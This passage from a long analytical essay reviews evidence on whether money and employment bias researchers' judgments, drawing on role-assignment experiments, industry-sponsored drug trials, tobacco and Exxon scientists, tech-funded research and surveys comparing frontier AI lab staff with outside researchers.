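Other experimenters did find that money had an effect. In a study by Chen and Gesche (2017), one of those that Schwardmann and colleagues compare, 99 people played financial advisers. Those who stood to earn a commission on one asset were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, which suggests that they believed their own advice.

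A bigger payment doesn't always persuade people more, though. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith asked participants to tell someone else that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, participants who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who got nothing, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed like enough reason to say something false, but $1 didn't, so people who got $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the task wasn't so bad. Moore and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain why pay mattered so little in their own experiment.

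If they are right, critics who focus on equity may be looking at the less important part of the job. Researchers who freely admit to being in it for the money can easily explain why they defend the lab in public, but those who joined out of conviction don't have that explanation, so they have to believe the defence.

### Why paying for accuracy may not help

The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments couldn't reliably stop exaggerating even when honesty paid better. People who exaggerate on purpose can stop, so the agents' bias had apparently entered earlier, when they were reading the documents and deciding what mattered.

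Several experiments suggest that people given a side favour it when they gather or weigh evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner report that bargainers gave more weight to the legal arguments that favoured them, and that this accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role on whether a pair settled. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters prepared more arguments for their own side than for the other, and think the debaters then failed to allow for this imbalance. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people assigned a role in a legal case came to see the evidence as fitting together in support of their side. This bias can arise without anyone inventing a fact, but it requires evidence that a reasonable person could weigh in more than one way, such as the evidence on tractability.

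Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested the explanation by giving the motorcycle case to 98 MBA students and having half of them write down the weaknesses in their own side after reading it. Without that step, the motorcyclists' guesses about the award were on average about $21,800 higher than the drivers', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap fell to about $4,700 and only 4% failed to settle. The exercise got students to use unfavorable evidence they already had.

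Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. In earlier work, participants who heard about the bias expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think they were immune. A lab researcher therefore can't claim much protection from having read the literature on motivated reasoning.

At the online debating competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no visible effect on the factual gap. It seemed to narrow the gap in confidence by about 4 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Debaters were less accurate than the competition's adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side, but this cost them on average only about €0.19 when the prize was €5 and €2 when it was €50. Because these losses were so small, the result does not show that a serious penalty for error would fail.

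Such a penalty would be hard to set up for beliefs about tractability, since the answer may not be known for years. People may also not know when they need to reconsider. In the last of Moore and colleagues' experiments, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

### When people learn what they stand to gain

Everyone in the motorcycle experiment read the same testimony. The only difference was whether they learned which side they were on before or after reading it. According to Autor, the experimenters expected the timing to matter because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

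Gneezy and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea with commissions. As Schwardmann and colleagues summarize the experiment, 900 online workers played advisers who would earn a commission for recommending a particular investment. Some learned about the commission before looking at the investments and others afterwards. Learning about it first made advisers about 34 percentage points more likely to believe that the client would prefer the investment that paid them. This is the largest standardized effect among the studies in that comparison. The experimenters didn't pay for accurate answers, so some of these answers may have been excuses more than beliefs.

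These results count in favour of a moderate who, like Carlsmith, formed and published a view before any lab offered a job. A salary that nobody had mentioned can't have biased that person's first reading of the evidence. A critic who blames the money has to show either that the person expected it or that the view changed later.

Unlike participants in the experiments, who could not guess which side they would get, someone who studies AI risk may hope for a lab job years before any offer.

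Forming a view before having a financial stake also protects only that initial judgment from the stake's influence. Debaters presumably arrived with opinions about immigration or the regulation of technology companies, and 15 minutes of preparation still affected their answers to factual questions they hadn't seen before. A researcher who decided in 2020 that alignment was solvable may have had no stake in the answer then, but will hold shares when judging the next model's test results.

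Publishing can also create a stake. Moore and colleagues point out that people tend to align their beliefs with positions they have already taken, because otherwise they would have to think of themselves as hypocrites. Someone who has argued in print for ten years that the danger is tractable has in effect already taken a side, whether or not a lab has paid them.

### Disclosing the stake

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that disclosure by auditors might make matters worse. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, they claim that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict an auditor has disclosed, and that disclosing it could make the auditor more biased. For example, an adviser who has warned a client might feel free to push harder, believing the client can look after themselves.

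Their article argued against a set of accounting reforms, and a reader would want direct tests of disclosure before applying its argument to AI researchers, though the experiments on assigned roles offer some evidence on both parts of that argument.

Advisers are poor judges of how much correction they need. Moore and colleagues asked the agents in the company sale how far their role had shifted their private valuations. The sellers' agents estimated about $0.9 million and the buyers' agents about $0.1 million, a total of $1 million, but the actual gap between the two groups was $7.8 million. In the experiment with flat pay, agents acknowledged about a third of the gap. So if a lab researcher says, "I own shares, but I have tried to correct for that," the listener can believe the researcher tried and still suspect that most of the needed correction is missing.

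Listeners may correct for bias better than Bazerman and colleagues feared, at least when they know the people and the setting. Schwardmann and colleagues asked adjudicators at the online competitions to predict how far apart the two sides would be. The adjudicators predicted a gap of about 10.5 points on factual beliefs, where the actual gap was 7.8, and 7.7 on confidence, where it was 7.2. They overestimated both gaps, so if anything they discounted too much.

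But adjudicators have watched many debates, and they were predicting the average of a group. Someone who learns that an AI researcher holds equity has no such experience. They know they should give the researcher's views less weight but have very little idea how much less.

### Professionals, careers and large sums

Most participants in these experiments were students or other members of the public, with a few dollars at stake and no professional reputation to protect. Staff at a frontier lab might be more careful. The limited evidence on professionals suggests that training doesn't make people immune to the effect.

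Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the others that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When the auditors put their own values on the disputed items, those working for the company again favored it more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Years of experience made no difference.

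The eight-point gap is modest, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. It appeared even though the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They also had no paying client and had only read a sentence asking them to imagine one.

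Of these participants, the auditors are probably the closest match for a safety researcher who evaluates models, since they were asked to judge rather than to argue for a side. A lab's policy staff, who may have to present the company's position to legislators, are more like the debaters. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, cites similar research on psychological experts who assessed criminal defendants. Given the same facts, those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

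Experience may reduce self-persuasion somewhat. The gap on factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience, compared with 10 among the rest. Experience made no difference to debaters' confidence in their side's case. Because experience was not randomly assigned, the smaller gap could also arise because people who are less prone to self-persuasion stay in debating longer.

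Extrapolating from a few dollars to several million, or from an afternoon to a career, is much harder. A career gives people more time to collect arguments for their own side and more chances to be wrong in front of colleagues, a risk few of these participants faced. A sum large enough to change someone's life might have an effect that no experimenter could afford to measure, or it might be so conspicuous that people take more care than they would over $9.

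Lab employees can also resign if they stop believing in the lab's approach, while participants in an experiment who stop believing in their side can do little except wait for it to end. If employees who lose faith tend to leave, those who remain will look more convinced every year, even if the job has never changed anyone's mind.

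## Findings from industry-funded science

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial and an estimate that industry pays for 70% of trials. That is far more than a psychology experiment costs, and the people who run the trials are professionals. However, studies of funding compare researchers' publications rather than their beliefs, and the funding was not randomly assigned.

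### Drug trials

Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review, by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and others, combines 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

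Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would too. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low. In the earlier invented example, the interested expert said "tractable" 1.5 times as often as the independent one, a somewhat stronger slant than Cochrane found in medicine.

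The reviewers found no difference between company-sponsored studies and others in how well they randomized patients, kept track of them or reported all the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the usual quality checks miss whatever causes the slant. They found one clue in six of the papers, where sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' conclusions did.

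None of this shows that the money caused the difference, because a company may only pay to test drugs it has good reason to think will work. The same doubt applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a 2023 study by Siena and colleagues. Of 409 influential trials with industry money, 89% favoured the sponsor, with 92% doing so when industry paid the full cost and 80% when it shared the cost. Industry influence could explain the gap, or companies may prefer to pay alone for the drugs they are surest of.

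Oostrom came closer to isolating the cause by comparing trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three other trials of the same two drugs, without Wyeth as sole funder, Effexor did better in only one.

The full comparison covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved in the trial, 47% of patients on the drug responded to it and 31% responded to a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. Averaged over all the drugs, the manufacturer's involvement made a drug look 49% more effective relative to the treatment or placebo it was tested against. Companies also tested better drugs than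 other funders did and chose weaker competitors for them, but the 49% excludes both advantages because it comes only from trials with the same pairings.

Sponsorship was still not randomly assigned. Sponsored trials tended to come earlier in a drug's life, when lucky results may have helped it win approval. Adjusting for time since approval reduced the estimated effect of sponsorship by just under a fifth. Most of the trials tested antidepressants, and the estimate for antipsychotics alone was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

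Much of the effect seems to arise after the trials are over. Oostrom found that a sponsored drug's results were more likely to be published if they were good, and that this pattern was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. When Oostrom added 77 unpublished trials to the comparison, the effect fell by about 20%, but many more trials are missing. Of 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered in advance, only 23% had results in the data, which suggests that companies and others ran about four trials for every one in the data. If each known unpublished trial stands for four, the effect falls by about half. If every trial in the data stands for four, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%. These calculations are rough and have wide margins of error, so publication bias could account for anything from a modest part of the effect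 to nearly all of it.

Unpublished trials would also explain why Cochrane's quality checks found so little, since reviewers can't grade studies they haven't seen. If a company runs eight fair trials comparing its drug with an equally good one, its drug should come out ahead in about four. If the company then publishes those four and one of the others, its drug will have won 80% of the published trials, even though every trial was sound and everyone who worked on them was honest.

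From 2005, the leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The effect of sponsorship shrank afterwards, and it was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other transparency rules changed in the same years, so registration may not account for all of the decline.

### How money gets into the results

According to the Cochrane reviewers, a sponsor can influence how a study's question is framed, how researchers design and run the study, how they analyse the data, which results they report and how they "spin" the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). A company can also leave a whole study unpublished. Whether any of these choices supports a charge of motivated reasoning depends partly on who makes it.

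Sponsors usually choose the research question. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which paid for extensive research on how inactivity leads to obesity. Tobacco companies promoted work on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Such findings can be true and important, and the scientists sincere, but the sponsor still benefits because the research draws attention away from its own products.

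Researchers are more involved in design choices, such as the standard of evidence a study uses. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that when Meta published internal research on whether its platform improved well-being, it counted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, set a stricter standard and adjusted for the number of things they tested. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1.5% of the time, but after the adjustment the researchers did not count it as significant. Either standard is defensible, but the one applied to benefits was easier to meet than the one applied to harms. In the drug trials, Oostrom found that measurable design features explained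 only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the margin of error allowed for up to 45%.

Interpretation is easiest to study in review articles, because reviewers summarize research that anyone can read. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined why reviews of the health effects of passive smoking reached different conclusions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and that reviewers with soda industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. This is the pattern to expect from the experiments on assigned roles, but it would also appear if companies sought out reviewers who already doubted the link.

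Companies often decide what their researchers can publish. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after a ban of several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by the company on a measure that failed, and think it unlikely that the first measure it tried worked. Four Meta employees have told the US Congress that the company deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

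Only interpretation and some of design depend on errors in the researcher's own judgment. Non-publication may account for most of what Oostrom measured, so a critic who cites drug trials as proof that lab researchers deceive themselves is stretching the evidence. The trials are better evidence that a company's published record can mislead people even when its scientists don't.

### Tobacco and oil

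For decades, tobacco companies publicly maintained that nobody had proved smoking harmful, although many of their own scientists had accepted in the 1950s that it was. They often pointed to the Council for Tobacco Research, through which they paid outside scientists, as evidence that they wanted to settle the question. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) surveyed those scientists in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*. The vast majority believed smoking was addictive and caused a wide range of serious, often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% "strongly" believed smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer. The industry responded that it sponsored studies without regard to their results.

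These scientists took the money and still believed that the product was deadly. By 1991, though, the evidence on smoking was overwhelming, which left little room for the motivated reasoning that Kunda described. A cancer researcher who denied the link would have had to explain away a great many deaths, while an overly optimistic alignment researcher faces no comparable evidence so far. Scientists who felt uneasy about their funding may also have been keen to tell a surveyor that it hadn't affected them.

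Tobacco companies could make use of scientists whatever those scientists privately thought. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, observed that the board of independent scientists who chose which projects the Council for Tobacco Research would fund had never publicly opposed the industry's position on smoking. Warner wrote that knowledgeable observers believed the industry meant the board's existence to reinforce public doubt about the hazards. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, written while the US Justice Department was investigating whether tobacco executives had lied to Congress, reported a similar worry about researchers who remained independent. An AI lab could benefit from employing a moderate in the same way. Legislators may be reassured that a respected and worried researcher works there, even if that researcher's actual estimate of the danger would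 alarm them.

Scientists at the oil company Exxon are a closer comparison with lab staff, because the company employed them. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003. Ten matched later observations within the margin of error, four forecast too little warming, and two forecast too much. On average, Exxon's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists predicted over a similar period.

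Supran and colleagues also scored each forecast on a scale where 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming the temperature won't change. The forecasts from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. Those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 have scored between 38% and 66%. Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody had "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions".

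Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. They disclose this, and it matters less because anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record.

These scientists forecast accurately while working for an oil company, which is evidence against the idea that employment always biases technical judgment towards the employer's interest. It may have helped that the company needed accurate forecasts for its own planning. It may also have helped that nearly all of the in-house projections came from work with academic co-authors, and that several appeared in journals where other scientists could criticize them. Lab researchers share some of these advantages, because a lab also needs to know whether its models will do what it wants.

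However, the tobacco and oil cases are poor evidence of how often company scientists keep their judgment. They became notorious because documents and surveys showed that the scientists' views differed from what the companies told the public. If a company's scientists had sincerely persuaded themselves of the view that suited their employer, there would be no such difference to find.

The labs' public position also differs from Exxon's, as Anthropic's warning to its investors shows. A closer parallel would be a lab whose staff privately doubted that anyone could control the technology while the company assured people that careful developers could.

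### Research on social media and AI

Technology companies control most of the data that outsiders need to study their products, which gives academics a strong reason to work with them. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties between their authors and technology companies. They counted funding or a job from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and joint work with the companies' employees, within the three to five years that each journal's rules cover.

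Nearly half of the papers (49%) had a tie of this kind, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Where the journal named an academic editor, a third of the papers were handled by one with a recent connection to a company, and none of the published papers disclosed it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add an estimate for anonymous reviewers and conclude that about four out of five papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. That figure is less certain than the others because they extrapolated from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

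The researchers define a tie broadly, and joint work, the most common kind, need not involve any payment. But the counts are probably too low in another respect, because when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They disclose their own ties, including Microsoft funding for a research centre where two of them work.

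Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that ties to the companies were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which concerned users who pass on false headlines. Ties were unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, where one would expect to find harms that a company might have to fix. The researchers did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies, and they can't tell whether the companies changed what scientists studied or supported those who already studied it. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years. This concentration is consistent with the kind of selection in Holman and Bruner's simulation, but it could also mean that companies seek out people who are already well known.

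AI research has even closer links to industry. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined nearly 59,000 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and by 2024 the share was more than a third. The field's main professional body did not require its authors to declare conflicts of interest. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted only papers at ten leading AI conferences that acknowledged company funding. Their share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These papers were about six times as likely to become highly cited as those with no acknowledged funding.

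High citation rates could reflect quality, since company money pays for the computing power that makes some results possible. The figures measure how much of the field has ties to industry and how much attention industry-linked work gets, but neither paper tests whether that work is biased in the companies' favour.

Undisclosed ties also appear in the debate over regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article by Bommasani and colleagues that called for policy to follow the evidence. Five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed positions at for-profit companies, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and the co-founders of several AI firms that regulation might affect. Their argument may still be sound, but readers who had to rely on their judgment of which evidence counts would have wanted to know about these positions.

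*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the moderates' own work. It covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics had come to do almost all the research on bias and ethics. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

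Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect and link it to commercial incentives. But the universities' figure was 6%, so most of the neglect can't be due to who employs the researchers. Outsiders also lack data on how people use the models, which would limit academics' research whatever their interests.

Social media companies seem to support little research on the part of their business most likely to embarrass them, but the AI companies concentrate on alignment, the problem that worries moderates most. A moderate could fairly say that the labs fund the right subject. However, these categories don't show which questions researchers ask within it. A lab presumably has more reason to fund a search for methods that work than a study of whether any method could work on a system far more capable than its makers, and the classification would count both as alignment.

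Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would come closer to measuring the effect of employment. This would remove the selection effect, but it would still be difficult to distinguish the influence of the salary from that of inside information.

### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

Oostrom could compare sponsors because psychiatrists rate depression on a standard scale, and in most antidepressant trials researchers can count the patients whose scores fall by at least half. There is no such scale for the claim that people will be able to control a much more capable AI, because it is a forecast about systems that don't exist. Some smaller claims are easier to compare. If a lab and an outside group ran the same safety test on the same model many times, and the lab's results were consistently more reassuring, that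 would be close to the case of Effexor and Prozac.

Knowing which result the sponsor wanted would also help. Wyeth obviously wanted Effexor to win. It is harder to tell what result a lab wants from a safety test. A test that exposes a dangerous flaw may delay a product, but it may also save the company from a disaster, and it makes the team that found the flaw look useful. To count the results that favour the lab, as the Cochrane reviewers did for sponsors, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as favourable. That is easier for the general message that careful companies can manage the danger, because the labs' interest in it is clearer.

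Competition helps to correct the record in medicine, but it may not do the same in AI. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 83% when comparing only industry-funded trials, and 39% when comparing them with academic or government trials. The larger figure makes sense because trials by rival drug makers are biased in opposite directions, and someone who reads both can allow for that. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals too, and each might happily publish evidence that the other's model is less safe. But both benefit from the belief that companies like them can make AI safe, so reading both labs on that question won't cancel out the bias.

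The tobacco grantees could have lost their funding and kept their university posts. Lab employees depend on one company for much more than research funding, and the company has a say in what they publish. If money influences grant recipients, it probably influences employees more. Employees also see more of the evidence, as the Exxon scientists did, which should improve their judgment. Studies of grants can't show which effect is larger. Some trials in the medical studies did involve company staff. In the 409 influential trials, results favoured the sponsor 91% of the time when an author worked for industry and 79% of the time when none did. But trials with an industry author may also have been more likely to be funded only by industry, so the gap can't be attributed to employment.

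Money could plausibly bias a forecaster's interpretation of evidence much more than it biases a double-blind trial with a standard outcome, because the forecaster has fewer constraints. In the medical studies, researchers had the most freedom when they wrote their conclusions, and sponsored conclusions matched the data less often. But the 49% figure can't be used to estimate how over-optimistic AI lab researchers are. Much of it probably came from trials that companies ran and didn't publish, and a researcher's forecast isn't picked by the company as the best of a batch.

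The comparison with drug trials therefore applies much better to a lab's report that its new model passed its safety tests than to a moderate's published essay on why the risk is tractable. The lab may have left some tests out, which is the kind of bias that medicine documents best. The medical remedy would carry over fairly directly, since the lab could publish the list of tests before running them and then report every result.

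## Surveys comparing lab staff with other researchers

Researchers' publications may differ from their beliefs, which surveys measure more directly. An anonymous survey can reveal views that contradict a funder's public position, as the 1991 survey of tobacco-funded scientists did. If frontier labs attract optimists, or make people optimistic, their staff should give lower estimates of risk than outsiders who know the subject equally well. Several surveys nearly test this, but most either group lab staff into a much larger category or include very few of them.

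### Industry and academia

The largest surveys show almost no difference between industry and academic researchers in how they rate the risks of AI. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in both groups. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median probability that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely well (12.75%, against 10% among academics), but both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad result.

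Respondents' estimates of extinction risk seemed to depend more on how much they had thought about it than on where they worked. The median estimate was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Moderates have usually thought about it for years, so the average academic may be a poor comparison.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for predictions hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their team at University College London ran a survey that did not ask for probabilities and collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of those who answered named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and another 4% named alignment and control. Karanam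 reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was consistent between academia and industry.

A person's greatest worry is a poor measure of how much risk they see. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might still name misuse as their greatest worry. The counts are also small. Since 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, perhaps 850 of the 3,718 answers came from industry and government combined, and 3.4% of those is about 29 people. A real difference of one percentage point between the sectors could easily go undetected.

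O'Donovan's team did find that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and that almost none named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. Both differences could reflect a stake in the industry. But researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and neither concern makes AI companies look good.

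Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and compared them by professional role. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry staff averaged 3.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for AI safety researchers. Yet of the three groups, industry staff disagreed most strongly that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

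The published percentages imply that only about 14 of these respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily explain the small gap between them and the academics. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents could choose only one role, so an alignment researcher at Anthropic could have ticked either "industry" or "AI safety". The answers therefore can't show whether safety researchers at labs differ from those elsewhere.

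In all these surveys, "industry" covers far more than the frontier labs. It includes, for example, an engineer who builds fraud detection software for a bank and has no particular stake in whether Anthropic can control its models.

### Frontier-lab staff

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He first asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do, or optimize for, what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

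Answers to the second question varied greatly between groups:

| Affiliation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Any stated affiliation except MIRI (22 people, including OpenAI) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| None stated (17 people) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| MIRI (5 people) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The second row includes OpenAI staff, so it understates how far they differed from the rest. If between three and ten of those 22 people worked at OpenAI, the mean for the others was between about 0.29 and 0.34, or 8 to 13 percentage points higher than OpenAI's. Typical answers were probably closer, because the median was 0.26 both at OpenAI and in the whole group of 22, so about half of the others must also have answered below 0.26. The gap in the means therefore comes mostly from the more extreme answers.

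OpenAI's staff look far more optimistic than MIRI's, but at most slightly more optimistic than the other safety researchers who named an employer. MIRI is no more neutral a standard than OpenAI, since people presumably choose to work there partly because they share its outlook.

Each of these figures is based on very few respondents. Nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation, although Bensinger had sent the survey there, and some of the 17 who named no employer may have worked at labs. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the large rise in the value of lab equity.

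Bensinger's first question comes closer to the tractability view. Respondents compared our future with one in which humanity puts a huge effort into technical safety, such as 10,000 top researchers working for 200 years. But a low answer could come from someone who thinks the problem is easy or someone who thinks research alone can't solve it. One respondent answered 0.2 to the first question and 0.9 to the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

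For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs, four who had left them and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Unlike in the earlier findings, those who expressed little concern were largely academics.

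Academics may have their own reasons to play the danger down. One told the interviewers that anyone who raised such scenarios in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some of the more sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do because they need to impress investors. Lab staff also said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, a selection effect that may apply to the staff themselves. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and referrals, so the proportions may not hold for researchers in general.

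These interviews are evidence against the idea that lab staff think AI is harmless, but much weaker evidence on whether they are too hopeful about controlling it. An alignment researcher at a lab could be more worried than most machine learning professors and still be more hopeful about control than an equally worried researcher who refused to join.

A forecasting panel could in principle be used to compare lab staff with other researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer questions every month. The paper reports only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but the forecasts mostly concerned how quickly AI would advance and spread. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

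In mid-2026, the panel forecast catastrophic risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 if AI progress was rapid before 2030, and a 2% chance if it was slow. The institute's summary does not give separate figures for lab staff.

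Lab staff are also hard to recruit. People at leading labs made up 18% of those Murphy and colleagues invited but only 8% of those who responded, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as everyone else. Murphy and colleagues gave lab staff's answers extra weight to compensate. This works if the lab staff who respond resemble those who don't, but those who are busy or nervous about their employer may be missing.

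Other surveys include company staff without reporting their answers separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, some of whom may work for organizations with a commercial interest in AI. They published the answers only in aggregate and argue that this limits the influence of individual interests. That seems doubtful, because if company employees gave lower estimates, they would lower the average by the same amount whether or not individual answers were published, and readers who saw only the averages could not detect the effect.

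Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter can't substitute for a survey because it doesn't show what employees who didn't sign think.

### Why a single survey can't explain a gap

Even a large survey of lab staff with a high response rate would leave the main question open, because it couldn't separate selection from employment effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* illustrates how much selection can matter. Before the event, its survey of an audience at Harvard (2026) found a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and timing probably explain some of the gap, but much of it likely comes from who decided to attend.

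The absence of a gap is just as hard to interpret. If optimists are more likely to join labs, but what they see there makes them more worried, they might give the same answers as outsiders after a few years, even though both selection and employment had affected the result. The matching medians in academia and industry could reflect offsetting effects like these.

Asking staff what they believed before they joined wouldn't help much. If Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, someone who now thinks the risk is manageable may sincerely remember always having thought so.

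### Asking the same people before and after

Researchers could separate the two effects by surveying the same people before any of them join a lab and again later. They would also need a matched group who did not join a lab. In the invented example below, the percentages are average estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

| Group | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a lab | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
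| Stayed outside | 24% | 22% | −2 points |

A survey of both groups taken only at the end would show a gap of eight points. Four of those points existed at the start and reflect selection. The other four appeared because the recruits' estimates fell further, and they measure the effect of employment provided that the recruits' estimates would have changed as much as the others' did if they had stayed outside the labs.

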